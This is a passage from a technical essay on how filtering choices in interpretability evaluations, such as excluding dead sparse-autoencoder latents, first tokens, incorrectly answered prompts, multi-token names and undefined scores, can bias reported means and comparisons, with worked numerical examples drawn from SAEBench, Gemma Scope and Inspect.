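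They propose mean-centring, which subtracts μ from the activations or, equivalently, starts the bias at the mean instead of zero. By default they centre on the geometric median, which worked better on some models. At the start of training, centring reduced dead latents from 83 per cent to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98 to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. At the end of a full training run on ESM3's middle layer, about 75 per cent of latents were dead without centring, about 25 per cent with AuxK, and almost none with centring. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations are, because removing the supposed cause nearly eliminated the effect.

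The one exception among their models was the genomic model Evo1, where 73 per cent of latents were dead at the start even after centring, and about 58 per cent were dead after training. Nearly all the variation in Evo1's activations lies along four of 4,096 directions, so only latents that point along those four can enter the top k. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally (PCA whitening) removed the remaining dead latents. Centring also doesn't prevent high learning rates or strong sparsity penalties from killing latents later in training.

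### Comparing the live latents of different models

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on GPT-2 and another on AlphaFold3 with these settings, and compares the mean scores of their live latents. The mean covers nearly the whole dictionary for GPT-2 but only 28 per cent of it for AlphaFold3. By the bounds in the previous section, the mean over the whole AlphaFold3 dictionary could lie anywhere in a range 0.72 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. A chart of mean score by layer in ESM3 would have the same problem, because coverage would rise with layer depth from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent.

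The formula for missing cases also doesn't capture how latents that die during training can affect the others. Filtering out a latent after training leaves the other latents' scores unchanged, but when one dies during training, the others have to represent more of what the model does and may turn out differently. Simon and colleagues point out that with 70 per cent of latents dead, a dictionary of 32,000 can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and each surviving latent may have to combine several. So the live latents in a dictionary with many dead ones are not a sample of the latents it would have had if none had died.

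Results on ESM3 give some idea of the effect. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, had at least one latent that detected them well (an F1 score above 0.7).

| Dictionary size | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The total of 187 is set independently of the dictionary, so leaving out dead latents does not change the denominator. If about 75 per cent of the largest uncentred dictionary was dead, as in the full training run on this layer, it had about 2,000 live latents, as many as the smallest centred one. It found 73 concepts, while the smallest centred dictionary found 100. This rough comparison suggests that the uncentred dictionary's live latents were worse at detecting known concepts, as well as being a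 smaller share of the dictionary.

Another of their measures could point the other way. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are to one another. On ESM3, centring gave about twice as many latents with a score above 0.5 in a dictionary of the same size. But if 75 per cent of the uncentred dictionary was dead here too, the centred one had four times as many live latents. In a dictionary of 1,000, for example, 50 of 250 live latents might score above 0.5 without centring, and 100 of 1,000 with it. The share of live latents scoring above 0.5 would then fall from 20 to 10 per cent, even though the user would have twice as many of them to work with. Simon and colleagues conclude that the surviving latents are more monosemantic with centring. They may be right, since they also looked at the whole distribution of scores and at a vision model,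 but the doubled count doesn't establish it.

A researcher who ranked the two ESM3 dictionaries by the share of live latents above 0.5 might therefore choose the uncentred one, which has fewer good latents and fewer known concepts. Centring every model first removes much of the difference in coverage. If many latents are still dead, as with Evo1, counts of good latents per dictionary are easier to compare than averages over live latents, provided the dictionaries are the same size.

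### Ordinary neurons, and averages that keep the dead latents

Ordinary neurons are rarely silent in the way that SAE latents are. To compare the two, Paulo and colleagues made neurons sparser by counting only the k most active ones on each token. This filter removes activations rather than whole neurons, though a neuron that never makes the top k would have no examples left and so would be dead for scoring purposes. The filter raised the neurons' scores, but they remained well below those of latents, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that latents are easier to describe. The filtered score doesn't measure the interpretability of neurons in general, however, because the model also uses the weaker activations that the filter ignores.

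Some evaluations keep dead latents in the average. *SynthSAEBench*, an extension of the SAE library SAELens, tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and reports the mean F1 score across all latents. A dead latent never activates, so its recall is zero and it presumably adds a zero to the mean. Another measure compares each latent's direction with the true features, which is possible even for dead latents.

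The results for Matryoshka SAEs show this effect. They had the best scores overall, but their performance dropped when they could use only a few latents per token. The researchers attribute this drop to dead latents rather than to a basic flaw in the design. Averaging over only live latents might have hidden most of the drop. The researchers could not have identified the cause from the mean F1 score alone, since a dictionary with many useless live latents would also score low. They could tell the two cases apart because the benchmark counts dead latents separately.

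## Tokens, positions and prompts left out

A latent that passes an activity filter still gets its score from only part of the text. Evaluation code skips certain tokens, ablation studies usually measure a latent at one or a few of the positions where it activates, and researchers who study how a model performs a task often discard some prompts beforehand.

### The first token

In most current language models, the first token of a text has far larger activations than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens, mainly in the Llama and Qwen families.

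A token in these models can draw on itself and on earlier tokens. The first token has only itself, so the attention block does the same thing to it in every prompt, which is to multiply its vector by a fixed matrix. In the early layers, this turns the vector towards one particular direction, s. One or two early MLPs then amplify whatever points in that direction. For a few entries of the vector, the MLP's output is roughly

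λ × (s·h)²

where h is the normalised vector that enters the block and λ is a very large constant. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so they get almost none of this boost. Later blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the large values stay in the residual stream until a few blocks near the end cancel them. In a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves, the largest activation was above 3,800.

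Whether a token produces large activations depends more on its position than on which token it is. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary first in seven models, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the tokens produced them. But *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B, when it gets no BOS token, has its large activations at the first full stop. In Gemma-2-2B they appear only if the text starts with a BOS token, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding a BOS token moved some of the large activations onto that token in Mixtral-8x7B but left their locations unchanged in two Llama 2 models.

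SAEBench masks special tokens because some existing SAEs never trained on them, and it cites Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. This is a fair reason, since a score on inputs that an SAE never trained on would tell us little about its training method. But a mask that looks for particular tokens can miss huge activations on other tokens. If a researcher turns off the automatic BOS token, the first token of a Llama text is an ordinary word with huge activations, and the mask doesn't remove it. A mask that drops the first position would catch this case, but would miss the full stop that has huge activations in Mistral.

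### How one token can change a score

Explained variance is a common measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If a text has 99 ordinary tokens, each at a distance of 1 from their mean, and the SAE reconstructs each with a squared error of 0.1, the explained variance is 1 − 9.9/99 = 0.90. Adding a first token that lies 100 away from that mean raises the sum of squared distances from 99 to 9,999, and the score then depends almost entirely on how well the SAE reconstructs that token.

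| Distance by which the SAE misses the first token | Explained variance over all 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | about 0 |
| 200 | −3.0 |

A negative score means the SAE does worse than replacing every activation with the mean. Including the first token can also make an SAE look better than it is on ordinary text, as in the first row.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that including the first position lowered one Gemma Scope dictionary's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. The cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, which is 1 when both point the same way, was 0.44 at the first position and about 0.93 elsewhere. Noël writes that the handling of special tokens can flip the sign of a comparison. This example shows only one dictionary's score turning negative, not a change in which of two dictionaries scores higher.

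The size of the problem also depends on window length. First tokens make up one in 128 tokens when windows are 128 tokens long, and one in 1,024 when they are 1,024 tokens long. Two papers that both include first tokens could therefore report different explained variances for the same SAE.

A masked score describes only ordinary tokens, which is usually what a reader wants. But many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token by default, so a researcher who plans to run a model on an SAE's reconstructions needs to know how the SAE reconstructs that position, or else leave the original activation there unchanged.

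### Where researchers measure an ablation

Researchers often test whether a latent matters by ablating it. If the latent has activation a and direction d, they replace the model's activation h at some token with h − a·d. They then compare the next-token probabilities before and after, typically with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged.

A latent activates at many positions, so researchers who switch it off to measure its effect have to choose where to do so. They usually choose the token where it activates most strongly, because its meaning is presumably clearest there and a single measurement takes little compute. But in six Gemma Scope dictionaries that Noël examined, the median latent was active at 103 positions in the test text, so one measurement covers about 1 per cent of them. The dictionary being tested also determines which position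 is measured. Suppose two dictionaries both have a latent for falcons. In one, the latent peaks in a sentence where the next word is obvious, and switching it off changes little. In the other, it peaks where the next word is open, and switching it off changes a lot. A researcher might conclude that the latent matters more in the second dictionary, even if the two latents would have equal effects when tested on the same sentence.

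To test how often this happens, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on 12 million tokens for each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. All six started from the same random values, so latent 500, for example, began as the same direction in each. One run was the reference, and each of the others changed one setting. Two kept the decoder (the matrix that turns latents back into activations) close to its starting values, one more strictly than the other. Of the other three, one had a learning rate ten times lower, one allowed 41 active latents per token instead of 82, and one read the training text in a different order.

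Noël then ran 384 sequences of 512 tokens through each model and sampled 240 latents that were active in all six dictionaries. Two dictionaries had the same top token for only 13.9 per cent of latents on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 per cent on Gemma-3-1B. Chance agreement on Gemma-2-2B would be 3.5 per cent, if each dictionary's top token were picked at random from the positions where the latent activates.

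To see how this affects comparisons, Noël split the variance in the measured effects into parts. One part reflects latents that have larger effects than others in every dictionary, and another reflects dictionaries in which all effects are larger. A third, the latent-by-dictionary part, is large when a latent looks important in one dictionary and unimportant in another. Readers would normally take a large value as a real disagreement between the dictionaries. Noël measured this part twice on the same latents, first with each dictionary at its own top positions and then with all six at shared positions, chosen so that even the weakest of the six activations was relatively strong.

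| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents compared | 93 | 53 |
| Latent-by-dictionary share of variance, own positions | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| The same, shared positions | 0.0% | 2.4% |

So most of the apparent disagreement came from measuring at different tokens. The method sets negative estimates to zero, so the 0.0 per cent means the estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

More text doesn't solve the problem. When Noël increased the test text from 96 to 1,536 sequences, the share of latents with a common top token on Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1 to 10.0 per cent. A longer text has more places where a latent could peak, so two dictionaries can differ in more ways.

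### How far the result goes

The rule for choosing shared positions could have favoured the result, because it avoids the tokens on which the dictionaries disagree most. Noël tested a second rule, having written down in advance how to judge it. This rule started from each dictionary's top positions and kept those where all six dictionaries had some activation. The latent-by-dictionary share was again 0.0 per cent on Gemma-2-2B but 6.3 per cent on Gemma-3-1B, so about half of the improvement on the smaller model depended on the choice of rule.

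The study itself also excluded most latents, because it compared only those that all six dictionaries activated at enough common positions. This left 39 per cent of the 240 latents for one model and 22 per cent for the other. Noël applied this filter to both sides of the comparison, so it cannot have created the difference between them. It probably made the problem look smaller, because the latent-by-dictionary share was much higher over the full sample, at 18.4 and 24.8 per cent with each dictionary at its own positions.

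Both models belong to the Gemma family, and 12 million tokens is very little training for an SAE; the SAEs in SAEBench had 500 million. Noël therefore checked the first finding on the six Gemma Scope dictionaries, matching latents by direction because each dictionary numbers them differently. Across the 15 possible pairs of dictionaries, between 30 and 48 per cent of matched latents had the same top token. Even among latents with almost identical directions, only about 60 per cent did. This confirms that fully trained dictionaries peak at different tokens, though less often than the small ones. Noël could not use them to test whether shared positions remove most of the disagreement, because that requires dictionaries with a common starting point, and no released set has one.

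Noël's paper also attributes 67.4 per cent of all variance to differences between positions of the same latent. This figure needs more caution because it comes from an early run on 96 sequences and, according to an appendix, later results supersede the table it belongs to.

That early run also led Noël to conclude wrongly, in the first version of the paper, that causal importance is not a property of a latent, because it changed so much from one dictionary to the next. Each dictionary had used its own top positions by default, so the variation could have come from either the dictionaries or the positions. Only 49 of the 5,436 combinations of latent and position were common to all six dictionaries. Noël measured everything again at shared positions, withdrew the conclusion, and kept the old table in an appendix.

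### The size of the intervention, and an audit

Researchers also have to decide whether to adjust for how much an ablation removes. Switching off a latent takes a larger vector out of the residual stream when the latent is more strongly active. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth.

Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. The trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones by raw KL divergence (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.96), but about 1.69 times the effect per unit of vector length (1.17 to 2.50). Both results were statistically significant and came from the same latents and measurements, so adjusting for length reversed the comparison. The samples were small, with 40 latents in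 one group and 35 in the other. Either figure can be the right one, because the raw effect measures what the model loses when a latent is removed, and the adjusted effect measures how sensitive the model is to that latent's direction.

Noël then looked at five published papers that switch off single latents and report the effect size. Four don't report the position where they measured it, at least in the sections Noël reviewed. The fifth, Anthropic's 2024 study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, used one hand-picked token. None reports an adjustment for the length of the removed vector, though one adjusts for something else. Noël stresses that the audit covers only what the papers report, and that some researchers may have applied these controls without mentioning them.

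### Keeping only prompts the model answers correctly

Many studies look for a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to be enough for a model to perform a task. They often use activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different prompt to see how the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the results apply only to the kind of prompts used, so any rule that selects prompts also limits the conclusion.

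Interpretability studies often keep only prompts that the model gets right. *Failure by Interference* (2025) did this when searching for the circuits behind language models' mistakes with closing parentheses. It removed prompts on which the model failed to predict the right token and replaced them with prompts it got right, so the final count doesn't show how many failed. SAEBench applies a similar rule in a test of whether changing an SAE's latents can alter one fact about a city or a person without altering others. The test uses only the 500 names and 90 sentence templates with the highest prediction accuracy.

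The rule is reasonable because a model that cannot do subtraction has no subtraction circuit to find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, that a model should generally perform a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful. Based on their accuracy figures, keeping only the subtraction prompts each model answers correctly would leave 88 per cent of the prompts for Llama-3.1 8B, 43 per cent for Gemma-2 2B and 29 per cent for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. A researcher would then be comparing the three circuits on different problems, and the smaller models' problems would presumably be easier.

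Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In indirect object identification, a standard task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is right 92 per cent of the time in MIB, where it can produce any token. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.1 per cent, but counts an answer as correct if the model ranks the right name above the other. The prompts also differed, but the looser definition probably explains much of the difference.

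### What circuits do when the model is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely known circuits reproduce a model's errors. They replaced everything outside a circuit with average activations and checked whether the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. The table shows their results for the name task and for a task in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The last column is a weighted average of the two before it.

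| Task and circuit | Share of prompts the model gets wrong | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Agreement on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, found by hand | 0.9% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| Names, found automatically | 0.9% | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Python, found by hand | 35% | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| Python, found automatically | 35% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

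On the name task, leaving out the model's errors raises the hand-made circuit's agreement by less than one percentage point, because errors are rare. Yet on about 85 per cent of the prompts where the model picks the wrong name, the circuit picks the right one, so studying the circuit would reveal little about why the model makes mistakes. On the Python task, the filter changes which circuit looks better. The hand-made circuit has higher agreement than the automatic one on prompts the model answers correctly, but lower agreement across all prompts.

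These figures show the effect of leaving out errors when testing a circuit. The study did not measure the effect of leaving them out when searching for one, because all its searches included the model's errors. On a set of difficult science questions, 38 per cent of Gemma's search examples were errors, and a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3 per cent of its right answers but only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. The mix of prompts does make some difference. When Zhang and colleagues searched for a name circuit using 500 errors and 500 correct prompts, the circuit they found reproduced 44.2 per cent of errors, compared with 11.8 per cent for a circuit the same method found on a set with about 1 per cent errors. Agreement on correct prompts fell from 97.3 to 91.4 per cent.

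One possible explanation is that errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. The researchers checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama on the difficult science questions, the gap disappeared in one such comparison, where the circuit reproduced 46.7 per cent of the close correct answers and 54.9 per cent of the errors. On the name task, the gap remained for every circuit in the table, so those circuits seem to lack something the model uses.

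The researchers found some of the missing parts, 63 combinations of attention head and position, and added them to the hand-made name circuit. On new prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75 per cent of the model's errors, up from 14 per cent, while agreement on correct prompts fell by only 0.41 points. Many of the errors depended on the object in the sentence. In 107 of 137 cases, the circuit switched back to the right name when the researchers replaced the information it took from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack". Researchers who studied only correct prompts would have had little reason to look for this influence.

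### Right answers for different reasons

A model can also answer correctly without using the mechanism being studied. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study where models store facts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.

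The researchers then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, and applied causal tracing to each. This method corrupts the model's information about the subject of a sentence, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For exact recall, the most important states were in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, as earlier work had found. The other two sets didn't show this pattern. The average over a nearly equal mix of all three still showed it clearly, even though two thirds of the prompts came from the sets without it.

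The paper doesn't claim that the earlier finding came from such a mixture, and its prompts are not a perfect match for it, since some are about invented people and have no correct answer. Still, the experiment shows that a filter for correct answers can leave several mechanisms in the data, with one dominating the average. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that standard methods can merge different mechanisms into one circuit, and it proposes grouping prompts by mechanism before averaging.

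### Names and answers of a single token

In their version of the name task, Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested. Zhang and colleagues did the same for names, places and objects. This restriction makes patching much simpler. If "Mary" and "John" are each one token, every word in the two prompts lines up, and a researcher can compare the model's scores for two tokens instead of two sequences.

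The same requirement sometimes excludes a whole model. In their subtraction test, Zhang and colleagues used only Llama-3.1 8B, because Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so an answer such as 42 is not a single token. They explain this in the paper, but a reader who saw only the chart might wonder why two of the three models are missing from one panel.

Single-token names are a biased sample of names, because tokenisers tend to give common words a token of their own. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) found that, in a list of 5,748 first names from US voter files, white people's names and men's names were more likely than other names to be single tokens. To test whether the number of tokens affects a model's behaviour, An and Rudinger recorded which wrong answers a model tended to choose for 686 names in questions about social situations. With the older language model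 BERT, these patterns were almost always enough to tell whether a name had one token or several, even among names of the same race and gender. The results for GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

A circuit found with single-token names has therefore been shown only for common names, which are disproportionately white and male, though it may work for other names too. An and Rudinger studied answers to questions, not circuits, so their results are a reason to check other names but don't show that the circuit would differ. A longer name does require an extra step, because the model has to combine several tokens before it can treat them as one person. A benchmark that covers several models narrows the list of names further, since each name has to be a single token in all of them.

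In its test of facts about cities and people, SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) keeps names that have several tokens but changes the latents only at the last token. This covers more names than a test limited to single-token names, but it leaves out any information that the model stores at the earlier tokens.

### Cutting long texts

Most evaluations also cut texts to a fixed length. SAEBench's probing test checks whether single latents can identify things such as the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review. Karvonen and colleagues keep only the first 128 tokens of each text in this test, to keep the amount of computation the same across tasks. The benchmark's reconstruction and automated interpretability scores also use 128 tokens, although the researchers trained their own SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens.

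The scores therefore describe how SAEs handle short passages. This may hardly matter for news articles, because the topic is usually clear from the first sentence. It matters more for a product review in which the customer describes the delivery first and gives a verdict at the end. SAEBench doesn't report how its scores would change with longer texts, but the counts by Paulo and colleagues showed that some latents activate only in longer windows. These latents can't contribute to a test on short passages, so the scores wouldn't reflect how well a dictionary represents long-range context.

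SAEBench also removes the beginning of computer code files. The test is to identify the programming language of a file, and many files start with a licence notice that gives no clue to the language. Karvonen and colleagues follow an earlier study in dropping the first 150 characters, or roughly 50 tokens, and call this a crude attempt to avoid such notices. If a notice is longer than that, the rest of it remains. In a file without a notice, the cut removes the opening lines, which often load other code using language-specific commands that would have made the language easy to identify.

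## Undefined scores and how they are filled in or skipped

A latent can pass every filter on latents, tokens and prompts and still have no score. The formula may divide by zero on the latent's examples, or the judge model may give a reply the code cannot parse. The program then has to fill in a number, leave the score blank or stop, and the published average depends on which it does.

### Where undefined values come from

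The simulation score is a Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. If either series is constant, the result is NaN. The true activations are constant for a dead latent, as in the earlier example. The predictions are constant when the judge predicts no activation on any token, for example because the description is too vague to match any particular word. Both cases give NaN, so the score doesn't show whether the description failed or the latent had no activations to predict.

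Other scores use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (P × N)

P and N are the numbers of activating and non-activating passages, W is the number of pairs in which the activating passage has the higher rating, and T is the number of ties. Guessing gives 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) calculates detection and fuzzing scores this way. Paulo and colleagues use the same calculation for two scores that take less compute. Surprisal tests whether a description helps a language model predict the activating passages, and embedding tests whether the description works as a search query for them.

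If a latent is active in every sampled passage, or in none, P × N is zero and the AUROC is undefined. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score can also be undefined, because it averages the judge's accuracy on activating examples with its accuracy on non-activating examples, and either accuracy is 0/0 if there are no examples of that kind. If the judge gives every passage the same rating, the AUROC is still defined, because every pair is a tie and the result is 0.5. The same useless description can therefore get NaN under simulation and 0.5 under AUROC.

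Latents often have no activating examples in a small sample of text. Of 300 candidate latents in Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found at least one activating example for 258 in 10,000 short passages from the Pile, but for only 215 in the same amount of Wikipedia. On a larger model, Apertus-8B, requiring ten activating examples per latent cut the number they could evaluate by 51 per cent.

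Ratios cause a different problem, because they can go wrong without ever becoming NaN. Loss recovered, in a form equivalent to the one used earlier, is

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

where L is the model's prediction error with a layer set to zero, with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, and with nothing changed. Suppose the layer hardly matters, so that zeroing it raises the error only from 3.00 to 3.02. If the error with the SAE is 3.05, loss recovered is −1.5. If it is 2.98, loss recovered is 2. A difference of 0.07 in the error, which would be trivial in most layers, moves the score by 3.5.

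Karvonen and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this when they trained SAEs on a model with random weights. Such a model predicts badly with or without any given layer, and they judged loss recovered "not meaningful" for it. They switched to a ratio of KL divergences. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the new denominator cannot change sign, though it can still be very small.

Their test of spurious correlations has a similar denominator. It starts with a classifier that has learned to identify professions partly by gender, and switches off the latents most related to gender. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If the classifier starts at 93 per cent accuracy and the best possible is 95, a change of one percentage point, or ten of the 1,000 test sequences, moves the score by 0.5.

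A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant, ε, to the denominator. The code comments in *Fix EOFs*, a batch of small edits to the Delphi library, describe this for Delphi's intervention score, which tests whether a description fits what a latent makes the model write. The program strengthens the latent, measures how much more probable the new text makes the description, and divides that increase by the mean KL divergence plus ε. If the intervention changes nothing, ε turns an undefined score of 0/0 into zero. The size of ε can also affect other scores. With an increase of 0.02 and a divergence of 0.001, the score is 20 without ε but about 1.8 if ε is 0.01.

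### Skipping, filling and clipping

Suppose a researcher scores five latents by simulation. Three have correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the correlations of the other two are undefined. The standard error in the table estimates how much the mean would vary between samples of latents.

| Treatment of the two undefined scores | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| Replace them with 0 | 0.30 | 0.126 |
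| Replace them with the mean of the others | 0.50 | 0.032 |

Replacing a NaN correlation with 0 gives it the score expected from guessing. For an AUROC, guessing would give 0.5, and a 0 would mean that the judge had ranked every pair of passages the wrong way round.

The handling of undefined scores can affect the mean as much as factors that researchers worry about, such as the choice of text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four very different collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. If 5 per cent of the scores were undefined, entering 0 instead of skipping them would lower the mean by about 0.034, roughly the width of that range.

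Replacing NaN with the mean looks harmless because the average stays at 0.50. But the standard error falls from 0.058 to 0.032, as though the researcher had measured five latents that agreed closely. A 95 per cent confidence interval shrinks from 0.25–0.75 to 0.41–0.59, although nobody has learned anything about the two missing latents. With n real scores out of m, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

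√[n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1))]

For large samples, this ratio is close to the coverage, n/m. At 70 per cent coverage, mean-filling makes the standard error about 30 per cent too small.

Statisticians avoid this with multiple imputation. They fill each gap several times with different plausible values, run the analysis on each completed copy, and use the spread of the results to estimate how much uncertainty the gaps add. *Imputation of missing values*, a manual page for the widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the library's model-based imputer returns a single filled copy by default. To get several, the user has to turn on random sampling and repeat the procedure with different seeds.

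Filling can also make scores look more reproducible than they are. To check reliability, van der Ben and colleagues repeat an evaluation with one setting changed and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the variance between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each latent's repeated scores. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5. For simulation scores, it was about zero when they changed only the random choice of example passages.

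In an invented example, every live latent has an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, so no latent is consistently better than another and the ICC is 0. If a fifth of the latents are dead and the program scores each of them 0 in every run, the variance between latents becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6², or 0.058, and the average variance within them becomes 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032. The ICC rises to 0.64 and passes the check because the filled-in zeros are the same in every run.

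Clipping, which moves any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it, is common for unstable ratios. It turns the loss-recovered values of −1.5 and 2 into 0 and 1, which look like ordinary results. Suppose loss recovered is 0.9 on an important layer, where the SAE avoids 4.5 of the 5.0 that zeroing adds to the error, and −1.5 on the unimportant layer above. The mean is −0.3 without clipping and 0.45 with it. Summing the numerators and the denominators before dividing instead gives 4.47/5.02, or 0.89. This method gives the unimportant layer little weight, so it suits measuring how much of the model's performance the SAEs preserve overall.

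In SAEBench's absorption metric, 0 is the best score, and Karvonen and colleagues give it to any test word that doesn't meet their criteria for absorption. If those criteria include the 40 per cent threshold described earlier, a word whose first letter no latent represents also gets 0. Their charts show 1 minus absorption, so the word appears there with a perfect 1. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs with many dead latents once scored so well on the metric.

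Programs sometimes count missing scores as zeros by accident. In *Nan is not captured properly*, sieu-n, a user of Hugging Face's public leaderboard for language models, noticed that some code for reading its results checked for missing scores stored as Python's "None", but they were stored as NaN. The check missed them, and the average became NaN. With the proposed correction, the average for about 40 of 2,000 models would be the sum of their available scores divided by four, the full number of tests. A model with 0.6 on three tests and no score on the fourth would average 0.45, as if it had scored 0 on the fourth.

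### Replies that the code cannot read

When a judge's reply is unreadable, the right treatment depends on what failed. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), applies this principle to Inspect, the institute's framework for testing what language models can do. If the model under test ignores the requested answer format, Inspect's standard scorers mark the answer incorrect and include the 0 in the average. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect records NaN with the reason "grader_failed", leaves it out of the average and counts the exclusion. If the scoring code crashes, Inspect records no score and, by default, stops the run.

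UK AISI gives the example of a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash and one unreadable verdict. If the user has allowed the run to continue after errors, the reported accuracy is 1/2. The accompanying record lists two scored samples and one unscored sample, with the crash logged separately.

Even this count can miss a failure. Suppose Inspect tests the same question twice, and the judge approves one answer but returns an unreadable verdict on the other. By default, Inspect combines the two into a score of 1.0 before counting, so the summary shows one scored sample and none unscored. The unreadable verdict appears only in the detailed log.

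In automated interpretability, the description is tested in place of a model, and the judge is the measuring instrument. By Inspect's logic, an unreadable reply from the judge is not evidence against the description. An unreadable reply from the explainer is harder to classify because it leaves the latent without a description. A researcher comparing explainers should probably count it as a failure, while one comparing dictionaries should run the explainer again.

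SAEBench's interpretability test shows how much the choice could matter. For each latent, Karvonen and colleagues give the judge 14 passages, four chosen because the latent activates on them and ten drawn at random. The judge lists the passages where it expects the latent to activate, and the score is its accuracy. If that list is unreadable, the code could skip the latent, give it 0, or treat the reply as an empty list, which would be correct for the ten random passages and score 10/14, or 0.71. If the other latents average 0.80 and 3 per cent of replies are unreadable, zeros lower the mean by 0.024 and empty lists lower it by only 0.003. Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been hard to tell SAE designs apart with scores of this kind, so a difference of 0.024 could decide a ranking.

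When a judge's reply is unreadable, asking again is usually better than filling in or skipping the score. Neuronpedia lists a temperature of 0.7 for its fuzzing judge, so the judge's replies vary at random and a second request may well produce a readable one. Inspect's built-in judges don't automatically retry an unreadable verdict.

Retrying doesn't help if the code itself causes the problem. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, an analysis of suspicious scores on a reading test called DROP, found answers that had stopped at a decimal point, such as 12 when the correct answer was 12.25. These answers made up 10 per cent of the cases in the analysis and would probably have been correct if the model had continued, but the leaderboard had counted them as the models' mistakes. Hugging Face concluded that correct results would require rerunning more than half of the examples.

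According to *missing classification values from automated scorer*, a support page from the evaluation software company Braintrust, one type of scorer leaves its results empty if the judge model lacks a feature the scorer needs. The page describes a pipeline that "fails silently", with the error visible only in the log of an individual request.

Some projects publish how often their pipeline fails. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, part of the manual for a medical-imaging benchmark, separates "no answer stated" from "undetermined". The first means the tested model never gave an answer, and the second means the judge was unusable and a simpler text search also failed. About 0.4 per cent of responses are undetermined. If every score lies between 0 and 1, leaving them out can shift a mean by at most 0.004, so readers can see that how they are handled hardly matters there.

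### What general-purpose libraries do by default

Researchers usually analyse tables of scores with libraries that have their own rules for missing values. In NumPy, Python's basic library for numerical work, the ordinary mean function returns NaN if any value is NaN, while nanmean skips NaN values. If every value is NaN, nanmean also returns NaN, but with a warning. Code from an evaluation library hosted on Hugging Face turns that warning off, with a comment that the NaN is "the desired behavior". A person running the program then has no sign that a metric had no valid scores until the NaN appears in the results.

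Missing labels, like missing scores, can remove rows. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 scored latents and calculates the mean score for each topic, but 150 latents have no topic label. In version 3 of pandas, the standard Python library for tables, the grouping function drops rows with a missing label by default. The resulting table covers 850 latents and has no line for the other 150.

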